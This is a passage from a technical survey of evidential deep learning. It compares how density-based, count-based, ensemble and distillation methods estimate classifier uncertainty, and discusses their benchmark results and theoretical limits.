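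In a similar test on CIFAR-10, one Prior Network scored 17.8 on out-of-range house numbers, close to the lowest possible score. That minimum depends on the mix of images, and is about 17.7 for 12,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and the 26,032 images in the standard house-number test set. The network must have rated nearly all the house numbers as more familiar than nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The comparison puts Prior Networks at a disadvantage, because on CIFAR-10 they were trained with only random noise as outside examples. Malinin and Gales had used CIFAR-100 photographs, and their networks were very good at detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar. Charpentier and colleagues rightly reply that developers often have no suitable outside examples, but their result doesn't show how well Prior Networks work when such examples are available.

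On ordinary house numbers, the Posterior Network scored 77.7 with a larger encoder, and the Prior Network scored 49.4. The Posterior Network scored slightly higher, 80.2, using its largest class probability instead of total evidence. Total evidence should be the better signal of unfamiliarity, so the density estimates probably missed some of what made these images unusual.

### One density for all classes

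Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replace the separate class densities with a single density p(z) for all the training data. A second output predicts the class probabilities, and the evidence for each class is

$$e_k = N_H\, p(z)\, \hat p(k \mid z)$$

When there are many classes, estimating a single density takes less computation than estimating one per class. The method can also predict quantities and counts by using other distributions in place of the Dirichlet.

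Charpentier and colleagues increase the budget $N_H$ with the number of latent dimensions rather than setting it to the number of training examples. They found that this helps the density cover the larger volumes of higher-dimensional spaces. It also partly addresses the problem of units, since densities in many dimensions can be extremely small. But the total evidence is then chosen in advance, so ten times as much data from the same source would produce the same density and the same evidence.

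Evidence also provably goes to zero far from the data. As almost any input to a ReLU encoder is multiplied by ever larger numbers, the density at its latent position approaches zero. The proof requires the density to have bounded derivatives, which rules out ever narrower spikes far from the data. It also requires that no latent coordinate be a fixed combination of the others within any region where the encoder is linear.

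The theorem covers the out-of-range images, but it doesn't rule out feature collapse. The earlier encoder that keeps $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ meets the theorem's conditions, yet it still maps the input (1, 1000) to the latent position 1, in the middle of the data. The theorem concerns the input multiplied by ten, which has the latent position 10, where the density is negligible.

### Scaling the scores by density

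The density-aware method that Yoon and Kim published in 2024 adds density only after training. They train an evidential network with the 2018 loss, using the exponential of each score as its Dirichlet parameter. They then fit one Gaussian per class to the features and add these Gaussians, weighted by class size, to get a single density. For a new input, they place the logarithm of this density on a scale from 0 to 1:

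$$s(x) = \frac{\log p(z) - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}, \qquad \alpha_k = \exp\big(s(x)\, l_k\big)$$

Here $l_k$ is the score for class k, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest log densities among the training examples. Values of s below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.

With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the training point with the highest density has parameters (54.6, 1) and an uncertainty mass of 0.04. Halfway down the density scale, the parameters are (7.4, 1) and the uncertainty mass is 0.24. At or below the lowest training density, both parameters are 1 and the uncertainty mass is 1.

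These outputs have the right general pattern, but they aren't counts of examples, because the formula doesn't include the size of the training set. Copying every training example a thousand times would barely change the Gaussians or the lowest and highest densities. s measures where an input falls between the least and most typical training examples, and the network's scores determine how much evidence that position produces.

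Negative scores can also make the Dirichlet strength rise as the input moves away from the data. If both scores are −3, the parameters total 0.1 at the densest point and 2 far from the data. The uncertainty mass K/S at the densest point would then be 20, which is invalid because a mass cannot exceed 1. Training for accurate classification may make such scores rare, but the formula allows them. Yoon and Kim also describe their prior as having parameters of zero, which would mean that an input far from all data has one unit of evidence for every class instead of none.

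Uncertainty provably rises with the average distance to the training data if density falls as that distance increases. This assumption fails when the data form two separate groups, because the average distance is lowest at the midpoint between them, where data are sparse.

The method improved on its 2018 starting point, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.6 to 91.1 per cent and the detection score for house numbers from 81.1 to 89.2. Density explains only part of the gain. Adding it raised the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting house numbers from 80.4 to 85.0 without spectral normalisation, but only from 84.5 to 85.5 with it.

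### Sample size, density and class probability

The 2026 method of Carlotti and colleagues comes closest to deriving evidence from a count. They had shown that the usual loss gives every training input the same total evidence ν, and they looked for a value that would vary between inputs. They set two requirements:

- Uncertainty should be higher where the training data are sparse.
- Epistemic uncertainty should vanish as the training set grows, while randomness in the labels may remain.

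In a small neighbourhood of an input x, they reason, the expected number of examples is approximately the sample size n times the density p(x). The expected number with label k is that number times the probability of label k at x. This gives the evidence

$$e_k(x) = n\, \hat p(x)\, \hat p(k \mid x)$$

A density model supplies the second factor, and a classifier supplies the third. The developer can train the two separately, and the classifier doesn't have to be a neural network.

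If both methods use the same space, Bayes' theorem makes n p(x) p(k | x) equal to $N_k$ p(x | k), the evidence in a Posterior Network. At 0 in the worked example, the sample size is 200, the overall density is 0.054 and each class has a probability of one half, so each class again gets evidence of 5.4. Both methods therefore have the same problem of units, which arises here because the reasoning about a small neighbourhood leaves out its volume.

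### The consistency theorem

Carlotti and colleagues prove that their method meets the second requirement. Suppose that, as n grows, the estimated density at a training input converges to the true density and the estimated class probabilities converge to the true ones. Then the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities. The proof has three steps:

1. The expected probability of class k is $(1 + n\hat p(x)\hat p(k \mid x))/(K + n\hat p(x))$. Dividing the top and bottom by n makes the prior's contribution vanish, so the expression converges to the true probability.
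2. The variance has $K + n\hat p(x) + 1$ in its denominator, which grows without limit, so the variance goes to zero.
3. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean when its variance is small, then gives the result.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one continuous distribution. It applies only to inputs from that distribution, so it does not cover the remote point, where the true density may be zero. An error in the estimated density there matters more as the training set grows. If the estimate in an empty region stays at 0.0001, the evidence rises from 0.1 with a thousand examples to 100 with a million.

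The conclusion also holds for methods that don't count local examples. If we set the density to 1 everywhere, the evidence becomes n times the class probability. The same three steps still work, although every input gets total evidence equal to the size of the whole training set. The theorem therefore supports multiplying by n, but not the claim that density makes the evidence a local count.

### Results on digits, photographs and spectra

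For handwritten digits, Carlotti and colleagues estimated the density of the raw pixels with a flow that models each pixel given the previous ones. For CIFAR-10, they fitted one Gaussian per class to 640 features from a residual network with spectral normalisation. The CIFAR-10 experiment therefore uses the density of learned features, whereas the definition and the theorem use the density of inputs.

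The Brier score, reported alongside accuracy and detection, is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a target, so lower scores are better. The target is the correct label for familiar images and equal probabilities for all classes for unfamiliar ones.

The new method classified digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. Its detection score for Japanese characters was 99.97, compared with 99.87 for Yoon and Kim's 2024 method, 98.3 for an ensemble of five networks and 96.0 for a Posterior Network. The Brier scores for those characters differed much more, at 0.001 for the new method, 0.49 for the Posterior Network and 0.61 for the ensemble. The ensemble could rank the characters as less familiar than digits while still labelling many of them confidently.

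The results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed.

| Method | Accuracy | Detection, CIFAR-100 | Detection, house numbers | Brier, familiar | Brier, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlotti and colleagues | 95.0 | 90.0 | 96.6 | 0.098 | 0.111 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.1 | 90.7 | 96.3 | 0.059 | 0.420 |
| Dropout | 95.3 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 0.073 | 0.611 |
| Yoon and Kim (2024) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 0.176 | 0.384 |
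| Posterior Network | 81.7 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 0.262 | 0.473 |
| Sensoy and colleagues (2018) | 75.4 | 75.9 | 75.2 | 0.352 | 0.049 |

With a single network, the new method detected unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble did, and it was much less confident when classifying them. The 2018 method had the lowest Brier score for house numbers, but mainly because it gave fairly even probabilities to all images, including familiar photographs.

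The third test used light spectra from the LAMOST telescope in China. The classifier learned to separate galaxies from quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies, and spectra of stars served as unfamiliar inputs. Its accuracy was 89.3 per cent, the same as the ensemble's. Its detection score was 67.9, compared with 74.2 for the ensemble and 53.2 for the Posterior Network. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the weak detection to features that stars share with the other objects and to the limited amount of training data. The result is a reason for caution about density estimates from small samples, because detecting unfamiliar inputs matters most when training data are scarce.

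### What each factor contributes

Carlotti and colleagues also removed the factors of their formula one at a time. The figures below are for CIFAR-10.

| Factors kept | Accuracy | Detection, house numbers | Brier, familiar | Brier, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95.0 | 96.9 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| Density and classifier | 95.0 | 96.9 | 0.765 | 0.000 |
| Sample size and classifier | 95.0 | 50.1 | 0.083 | 0.641 |
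| Sample size and density | 10.0 | 96.9 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

Removing the sample size divides every evidence value by the same number, so accuracy and detection do not change. But the Brier score for familiar photographs rises from 0.098 to 0.765, close to the 0.9 that a classifier would score by always giving ten classes equal probabilities. The score rises because evidence of around one is too little to outweigh the ten units that the prior adds.

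Since the class probabilities sum to one, the total evidence is n times the density. The method therefore ranks inputs by uncertainty in the same order as the density alone, which Mukhoti and colleagues had already used for ranking. The formula is new in combining the density with the class probabilities in one Dirichlet distribution, and the Brier scores measure how well this works.

### Published scores and reruns

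Carlotti and colleagues retrained the competing methods instead of copying their published scores, and some of the retrained versions scored well below the published results. Yoon and Kim quote the published CIFAR-10 figures for the 2018 method.

| Method and measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 method, accuracy on digits | 99.3 | 91.7 |
| 2018 method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 83.6 | 75.4 |
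| 2018 method, detection of house numbers | 81.1 | 75.2 |
| Posterior Network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 81.7 |
| Yoon and Kim (2024), accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Yoon and Kim (2024), detection of house numbers | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| Yoon and Kim (2024), detection of CIFAR-100 | 86.0 | 83.2 |

The digits result is the most surprising, since both papers used a version of LeNet and the task is easy. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points over four runs, so at least one run probably failed to train properly. On the spectra, which have two classes, its average accuracy was 50 per cent. Three other evidential methods scored 77 per cent, the same as labelling every object a quasar.

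Carlotti and colleagues also used the same large residual network for their own method, the 2018 method, dropout and the ensemble, but the Posterior Network and Yoon and Kim's method kept their original, older designs on CIFAR-10. Some of the six-point lead in accuracy over Yoon and Kim therefore probably comes from the network. The method still leads in detecting house numbers when compared with the published score, 96.6 against 89.2, but the same caveat applies. The comparison with the ensemble is fairer, and there the advantage is mainly in the Brier scores for unfamiliar images.

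### How the scale is set in practice

In 784 or 640 dimensions, a raw density can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Carlotti and colleagues therefore standardise the log density by subtracting its average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation, then take the exponential to get the density factor.

After this step, a training image with average log density has a density factor of one. The CIFAR-10 training set had 40,000 images, so such an image gets evidence of 40,000, as if every training image were its neighbour. Its uncertainty mass is 10/40,010, or 0.00025. The uncertainty mass reaches one half when the log density is 8.3 standard deviations below average.

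Standardising removes the dependence on units, because multiplying all the features by ten shifts every log density by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels that shift. But dividing by the standard deviation changes the ratios between densities. If a class's 640 features follow a Gaussian distribution, the log density has a standard deviation of about 18 within that class. A region ten times as dense as another then gets only 14 per cent more evidence.

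The following table compares the methods with a count in a fixed neighbourhood, assuming the encoder and class scores stay the same.

| Method | Evidence with ten times the training data | Evidence in a region ten times as dense |
|---|---|---|
| Count in a fixed neighbourhood | 10 times | 10 times |
| Posterior Network | 10 times | 10 times |
| Natural Posterior Network | unchanged | 10 times |
| Yoon and Kim (2024) | about the same | depends on the scores |
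| Carlotti and colleagues, as tested | 10 times | about 1.14 times with 640 features |

Posterior Networks compute evidence in the right proportions if the encoder is fixed, but training also changes the encoder, which changes the volume that one unit of density represents.

Benchmarks can't determine the right scale for the evidence. Carlotti and colleagues multiplied all the evidence by factors from 0.1 to 10 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy and detection didn't change. The Brier score improved from 0.115 to 0.092 for familiar photographs but worsened from 0.213 to 0.419 for CIFAR-100. They describe the stable results as robustness to errors in the density. This is an advantage for detection, but it also means that a hundredfold difference in evidence can go unnoticed in the usual tests.

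They also added random noise to the standardised log density. Noise with a standard deviation of 2, which typically changes the density several-fold, lowered the detection score for CIFAR-100 only from 90.1 to 87.3. A standard deviation of 5 lowered it to 80.0.

### When unfamiliar images look likely

All these methods depend on the density being low for unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the density it gave to new images in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, and images of house numbers, which the model had not been trained on, averaged 2.39.

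Over the 3,072 dimensions of each image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number was higher by a factor of roughly $10^{994}$. The formula for evidence would therefore give the house numbers far more support than the photographs the model was trained on.

The whole distribution of house numbers had shifted towards higher densities, so a few unusual images didn't cause this. The same thing happened with a model trained on clothing and tested on digits, with an autoencoder, and with a model that predicts pixels in sequence. Stopping training early didn't help. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the part of the flow's formula that corrects for stretching, but a flow that stretches space equally everywhere had the same problem. Their analysis of that simpler flow suggests that the spread of the data is the cause, because images that vary less around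 a similar average can fall where the model's density is highest.

Even with a perfect density model, an input can get enormous evidence in a region with no training data. In the earlier example with 256 independent features, the density at the empty centre is about $10^{55}$ times the density at a typical example.

One response is to check whether an input's density is typical of the training data instead of whether it is high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this approach and reports cases where it fails too. For a flow trained on celebrity photographs, a set of CIFAR images was closer to the typical density than new celebrity photographs were, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and accept the new photographs. Other kinds of model had less overlap on the same images, so the outcome depends on the model as well as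 the data.

The failure also depends on which images the flow was trained on. A flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers. Handwritten digits are very simple images, and most unfamiliar images are more complicated. The good results that Carlotti and colleagues got with a pixel density on digits are therefore weak evidence that pixel densities work in general.

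Estimating the density of learned features avoids much of this difficulty, which is partly why Charpentier and colleagues chose a small latent space. Performance dropped when they increased the number of latent dimensions to 32. However, a smaller space also makes it easier for the encoder to discard the differences that would reveal an unfamiliar input.

Fitting a separate Gaussian to each class's features requires many examples per class. With 640 features, each covariance matrix contains about 205,000 separate numbers. The density formula uses the inverse of this matrix, which doesn't exist unless the class has at least 641 examples. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A developer can share one matrix between classes or add a constant to the diagonal of each class's matrix, but the evidence for a rare class then depends heavily on that choice.

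A single Gaussian can also assign high density to a gap in the data. Suppose a class has 50 examples around −5 and 50 around 5, each group with a standard deviation of one. The best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, where it gives evidence of 7.8, compared with 4.8 at the centre of either group. The evidence is therefore highest at a point five standard deviations from both centres, and collecting more data from the same source would only increase the evidence there.

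## Whether a local count measures what the classifier does not know

An accurate count of similar training examples can still be a poor guide to what a classifier can learn from them. Neighbour counts and density estimates rest on the same premise as the 2018 goal, that a classifier has learned little about an input if it has had few similar training examples and a lot if it has had many. Liu and colleagues call awareness of distance from the training data a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates.

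### When a count gives the right distribution

Suppose an input has n neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $p_k(x_i)$ be the true probability of class k at neighbour i. If each label is an independent draw, the probability of all the labels is the first product below. If the neighbours also share the input's own class probabilities $p_k$, it simplifies to the second:

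$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{y_i}(x_i) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{n_k}$$

Multiplying the probability of the labels by a flat prior gives the Dirichlet distribution with parameters $n_k + 1$, as in the urn example. This derivation assumes that the labels are independent, so that their probability is a product, and that they share the same class probabilities, so that every factor depends on the same unknown.

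The second condition can fail badly even with plenty of data. Suppose the probability of a cross is 0.9 at the input and falls evenly to 0.5 at the edges of the neighbourhood, so that it averages 0.7 across the neighbourhood. With 1,000 neighbours, about 700 are crosses, and the Dirichlet distribution puts the probability between 0.67 and 0.73 with 95 per cent confidence. More examples would only narrow that range around the wrong value. A neighbourhood a tenth as wide contains about 100 examples, 88 of them crosses, and gives a range of roughly 0.80 to 0.93, which includes the true value of 0.9.

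### Five hard cases

Suppose a training set contains a thousand copies of one image. Counting each copy gives evidence of 1,000 and an uncertainty mass of 0.002. A reasonable observer would treat the copies as a single example, which gives an uncertainty mass of 0.67. If a thousand people had labelled the image independently, their answers would be good evidence about how people label that image, but not about how they label similar images.

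Near-copies, such as successive frames of a video, fall between exact copies and distinct examples. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019), a paper on training with rare classes, proposes a discount for overlapping examples. If a class has room for N distinct examples, the j-th one collected adds $\beta^{j-1}$ to the total, where $\beta = (N-1)/N$. With N = 100, the first hundred examples count as 63 and a thousand count as just under 100. With N = 1, any number of copies counts as one. The same discount could apply within a neighbourhood, but someone would have to choose N for each neighbourhood.

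Suppose an annotator has labelled thirty crosses near the input as circles. The count gives "circle" a belief of 0.94. An observer with no reason to doubt the labels would agree, but one who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the annotator had swapped the two labels throughout would still think so after thirty labels, or after thirty thousand from the same person. Independent mistakes are easier to notice. If one label in ten were wrong at random, about three of the thirty neighbours would have a different label from the rest, and the opinion would show some dissonance.

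The third case is a simple rule that holds far beyond the data. A courier adds a surcharge to parcels over 20 kilograms, and the training set covers parcels up to 40 kilograms. For a parcel of 500 kilograms, the count is zero and the uncertainty mass is one. Most people would be almost certain that the surcharge applies, but they rely on knowledge of how couriers charge. The examples alone don't rule out that the courier treats very heavy parcels differently, for instance by refusing them.

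The count is again zero in a wide gap between a tight cluster of crosses and a tight cluster of circles. An observer would probably be uncertain there too, because a boundary anywhere in the gap fits the data equally well. Oberdiek and colleagues' method likewise treats the boundary between two crescent-shaped classes that don't overlap as outside the data, and its epistemic uncertainty there falls when the classes are spread out enough to meet. If both clusters contained crosses, the observer might reasonably be more confident than a count of zero implies, just as someone who has seen a statue photographed in the morning and the evening can expect to recognise it at noon.

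The last case is a rare class beside a common one. Suppose a new scan has three neighbours with a rare disease and thirty with a common one. The uncertainty mass is only 0.06, because the common cases supply most of the evidence. But the expected probability of the rare disease is 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly half its value. The count also can't show how the hospital collected the scans. If it kept every common case but only one rare case in ten, the two diseases are about equally likely for this patient.

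### Variation under retraining

Jürgens and colleagues start from a different idea of ignorance. A classifier's prediction depends on which examples happened to be in its training set, so they ask how much the prediction would vary if someone retrained the classifier on fresh samples of the same size. Let $\mathcal{D}_N$ be a random training set of N examples from the data source P, and let $\theta_{\mathcal{D}_N}(x)$ be the class probabilities that an ordinary classifier predicts for x after training on it. Their reference distribution is

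$$q_N(\theta \mid x) = \mathbb{P}\big(\theta_{\mathcal{D}_N}(x) = \theta\big), \qquad \mathcal{D}_N \sim P^N$$

To estimate how predictions for an input x are distributed across possible training sets, one draws many training sets, trains a classifier on each and records its prediction for x. An evidential network trained on a single set should ideally output a distribution close to this one.

In simple cases, the variation in a classifier's prediction across retraining nearly matches the spread of the Dirichlet distribution from the local count. Suppose a classifier reports the share of crosses among sixty neighbours, in a place where both labels are equally likely. Over fresh samples, this share has a standard deviation of 0.065, and the Dirichlet distribution has one of 0.063. The two measures differ where every label is a cross. The share is then one in every sample, whether there are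 three neighbours or thirty, so retraining shows no variation. The Dirichlet distribution still has a standard deviation of 0.16 with three neighbours and 0.03 with thirty.

Jürgens and colleagues point out that the reference distribution depends on the type of model, the loss and the training algorithm. They therefore regard it as the distribution to expect if the evidential network and the ordinary classifier are built and trained in compatible ways, not as the true epistemic uncertainty.

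### Three theorems and a simulation

Jürgens and colleagues prove three results about whether evidential training recovers this distribution:

1. If the loss uses only the expected class probabilities and has no penalty, many Dirichlet distributions minimise it equally well. The amount of evidence is then arbitrary.
2. If the loss is averaged over the Dirichlet distribution without a penalty, a flexible enough network can minimise it by being completely certain at every training input, as Bengs and colleagues had shown for a single coin. Predictions from a limited sample do vary, so this can't match the reference.
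3. If the loss includes a penalty for departing from a fixed distribution, then for any data source there are a penalty weight and an input for which the output differs from the reference.

The third result shows only that some penalty weight fails, but its proof is more informative. The proof treats the penalty as a limit on the total certainty or uncertainty across the training examples, and the developer sets that limit by choosing the weight. The penalised cross-entropy fixes total evidence in advance, but the reference distribution usually narrows as the training set grows, so no single weight can suit every sample size.

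Their simulation used a single feature x. Training inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the first class was $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. Labels this random require many examples to estimate the probability precisely, even though the task looks easy. For each training set size (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), the researchers drew 100 new training sets and trained a small network on each. They then compared the spread of these networks' predictions with the output of evidential networks of almost the same design, including at inputs from 0.5 to 1, where there were no training data.

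Without a penalty, the network trained on the averaged loss was almost completely certain at every sample size. A penalty widened its intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. The network trained on the loss of the expected probabilities was less certain in the run shown, but another run on the same data could produce very different output. Changing the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.5 didn't bring the outputs consistently closer to the reference. These results come from small networks on one artificial problem, but the reference can be measured for that problem, which is rarely possible with photographs.

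### What retraining leaves out

The definition assumes that training always finds the best fit. In practice, a network's predictions also depend on its random starting parameters and the order of the examples. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) extends the reference distribution to include this randomness. The total variance is then the sum of the average variance between training runs on the same data and the variance between datasets after averaging over runs. An ordinary ensemble, whose members all train on the same data, captures only the first.

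The researchers tested this on networks that predict a quantity rather than a class. They trained networks on 20 datasets, with ten starting points for each, and compared the variation in predictions with that of an ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble underestimated the total variation, as did networks trained on bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of a single training set.

Variation between networks also does not reveal mistakes that they all make. In the same experiment, part of the curve was difficult to learn and had almost no noise. The networks in the ensemble all made the same error there, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low and the error appeared as noise in the data. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds. The mislabelled crosses are a similar case, since new samples labelled by the same annotator would repeat the mistake.

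The effect of the thousand copies depends on how the classifier is retrained. In a bootstrap sample drawn with replacement, an image that occurs once is missing about 37 per cent of the time, but one with a thousand copies is practically never missing. Bootstrapping therefore amounts to treating the copies as independent evidence, just as the count does. Fresh samples could correct this because they would contain different images, but they are usually unavailable.

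Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, nevertheless give a good theoretical reason to use the bootstrap. They prove that, as the training set grows, the ratio between its estimate of mutual information and the Bayesian value approaches one. For two classes, both are approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

where p is the true probability and $\hat p$ the predicted one. If $\hat p$ is the share of crosses among n neighbours, its variance is p(1 − p)/n and the expression becomes 1/(2n). A Dirichlet distribution based on a large count gives the same value, so retraining and counting agree when the count's assumptions hold.

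The theorem requires that the model can represent the true class probabilities and that the data determine its parameters. Jain and Bates accept that this is doubtful for neural networks, and their experiments support the doubt. They separated variation caused by resampling the data from variation caused by the random seed, which controls the starting parameters and the order of examples. On CIFAR-10, resampling contributed only about 11 per cent as much variation as the seed. The figure was 30 per cent on ImageNet, 37 per cent on news articles and 66 per cent on a set of 900 skin images.

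If the data determined a single best fit and training found it, different seeds would make no difference. The large effect of the seeds therefore suggests that these networks are far from the situation the theorem describes. It also means that much of an ensemble's disagreement comes from the training procedure, although more data may reduce that disagreement too. The CIFAR-10 comparison alone required training 650 networks, so the method is impractical for everyday use.

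### Distilling many networks into one

Shen and colleagues reduce the cost at prediction time by training one network to imitate many. Their method, bootstrap distillation, works as follows:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Record the M lists of class probabilities for every training input.
4. Train a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution under which those lists are likely.

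If $p^{(j)}(x_i)$ is the prediction of classifier j for training input i, the last step minimises

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log D\big(p^{(j)}(x_i)\,\big|\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}(x_i)\big)$$

The targets are now lists of probabilities, so they give the network information about their spread that a single label can't provide. But the sum includes only training inputs, so even if the M classifiers disagree at the remote point, this loss doesn't train the final network to reproduce that disagreement.

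The next table gives detection scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with uncertainty measured by mutual information. Ensemble distillation applies the same idea to classifiers that differ only in their random seeds.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse divergence | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Sensoy and colleagues (2018) | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
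| Penalised cross-entropy | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

Bootstrap distillation has the highest average score, but penalised cross-entropy does slightly better on two of the four tests and needs only one trained network. The Prior Network's low scores conflict with the much better ones Malinin and Gales reported. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalisation layers, and removing them improved the scores.

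Distillation had a larger advantage on CIFAR-100, where ensemble distillation averaged 75.7 over the four kinds of unfamiliar image, compared with 70.6 for penalised cross-entropy and 66.9 for the 2018 method. Shen and colleagues report that bootstrap distillation also did well.

They claim a similar advantage in selective classification, where a classifier withholds its most uncertain answers, but their figures don't clearly support it. Bootstrap distillation scored 90.3 on CIFAR-10 and 85.7 on CIFAR-100 for separating wrong answers from right ones. Fisher-EDL, a single-network variant of the 2018 method, scored 90.4 and 86.1. However, bootstrap distillation classified 65.4 per cent of CIFAR-100 images correctly and Fisher-EDL only 55.9 per cent, so a user might still prefer the distilled network.

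The final network makes a prediction in one pass, so the extra computation happens during training. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 bootstrap classifiers, and detection improved as they used more, particularly on CIFAR-100. A developer who retrains a classifier every week would have to repeat the extra computation each time.

### Fitting a Dirichlet distribution to an ensemble

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, skip the second round of training. They keep the whole ensemble and fit a Dirichlet distribution to its predictions for each new input. If the networks' probabilities for class k have mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, the Dirichlet strength and parameters are

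$$S = \frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{\sigma_k^2} - 1, \qquad \alpha_k = \mu_k S$$

The method estimates S separately for each class and averages the estimates. For two classes, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, S is 24 and the parameters are (12, 12).

Here S measures agreement between networks. If they all give probabilities close to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.001, S is about 9,900, no matter how few examples lie nearby. If they disagree strongly, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, S is 0.56, and the formula K/S would give an invalid uncertainty mass of 3.6. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki avoid this invalid value by ranking inputs according to the total variance of the class probabilities.

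They tested the method on DermaMNIST, a collection of 10,015 skin images in seven classes, with 50 networks trained on the same data from different seeds. They used separate images to set the threshold for withholding answers, aiming for an error rate of 10 per cent. The table compares the ensemble with two evidential networks on 1,002 test images.

| Method | Accuracy on all images | Images answered | Accuracy on those |
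|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 79.7 | 701 | 89.9 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | 76.1 | 634 | 91.3 |
| Evidential, squared error | 75.2 | 559 | 91.4 |

The ensemble answered about 630 images correctly, compared with 579 and 511 for the others. Some of this gain comes from averaging 50 classifiers, which usually improves accuracy. The two evidential networks also made fewer errors than the target allowed, so with a better threshold they could probably have answered more images. But the method is more stable in practice. When Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki ranked images using one ordinary classifier at a time, the share it could answer at a 10 per cent error rate varied from 56 to 69 per cent between seeds.

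### The four test points

The table below compares the two measures and adds the sparse region. For retraining, it assumes a classifier that reports the share of nearby labels, in regions where the labels are either unanimous or evenly random.

| Place | Uncertainty mass from count | Standard deviation from count | Standard deviation under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, among 30 crosses | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
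| 2, among 30 circles | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3, 30 of each | 0.03 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| Among 3 crosses | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 4, remote | 1 | 0.29 | depends on the model |

This classifier has no neighbours at the remote point, so it gives no answer there. A neural network always gives an answer, and retrained networks may give the same answer. Suppose crosses lie around 1 and circles around −1, and each retrained network gives a point x the score wx + b, with w between 3 and 5 and b between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0, the predicted probability of a cross ranges from 0.38 to 0.62. At x = 1, it ranges from 0.92 to 0.996. At x = 100, every network predicts a cross with near certainty, so the networks barely disagree at the point where, under the 2018 goal, uncertainty should be highest.

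In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested ensembles and dropout on two-dimensional data, using two flat clusters and two crescents. Both methods were uncertain near the boundary between the classes but had low uncertainty far from the data. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) reports the same for the crescents, and *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (2021) reports it with eleven small networks. In the 2021 paper, adding a loss term that rewards networks for differing from one another made their uncertainty grow with distance from the data and, on average, improved the detection of unfamiliar images. But the ensemble's uncertainty then also depends on the strength chosen for that term.

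Tests on two-dimensional data may exaggerate the problem. *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (2022) places clusters along a curve in a higher-dimensional space, which is closer to how images are thought to lie among all possible arrangements of pixels. The data then do little to determine where the boundary should lie outside the curve. The networks in an ensemble placed it differently and disagreed in every direction off the data. This may help explain why ensembles often detect unfamiliar photographs well, but their disagreement still depends on how freely the networks can vary.

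### Choosing between the measures

The choice between a local count and retraining depends mainly on whether one trusts the model to extrapolate. In the parcel example, retrained classifiers would all place the threshold near 20 kilograms and agree about the 500-kilogram parcel. If there is good reason to believe in a threshold, their agreement is justified, and using a local count discards useful knowledge. Retraining works best in such cases because it lets distant examples support a prediction and shows how much that prediction depends on the particular training sample.

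A count is more useful when nobody knows whether the learned rule holds outside the training data. If a tropical disease broke out in a polar region, a hundred retrained networks could all extrapolate in the same mistaken way and give the same wrong diagnosis. A count of zero similar cases depends only on the chosen measure of similarity, not on how those networks extrapolate. A doctor can also check the count by looking at the nearest cases.

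Jiménez and colleagues recommend using several methods together because each captures a different source of uncertainty. In their view, distance-based methods detect inputs unlike the training data but not systematic error. Combining a count with retraining would detect both the remote parcel and the unstable boundary, but not the thirty mislabelled crosses. Finding those requires labels from someone other than the original annotator.

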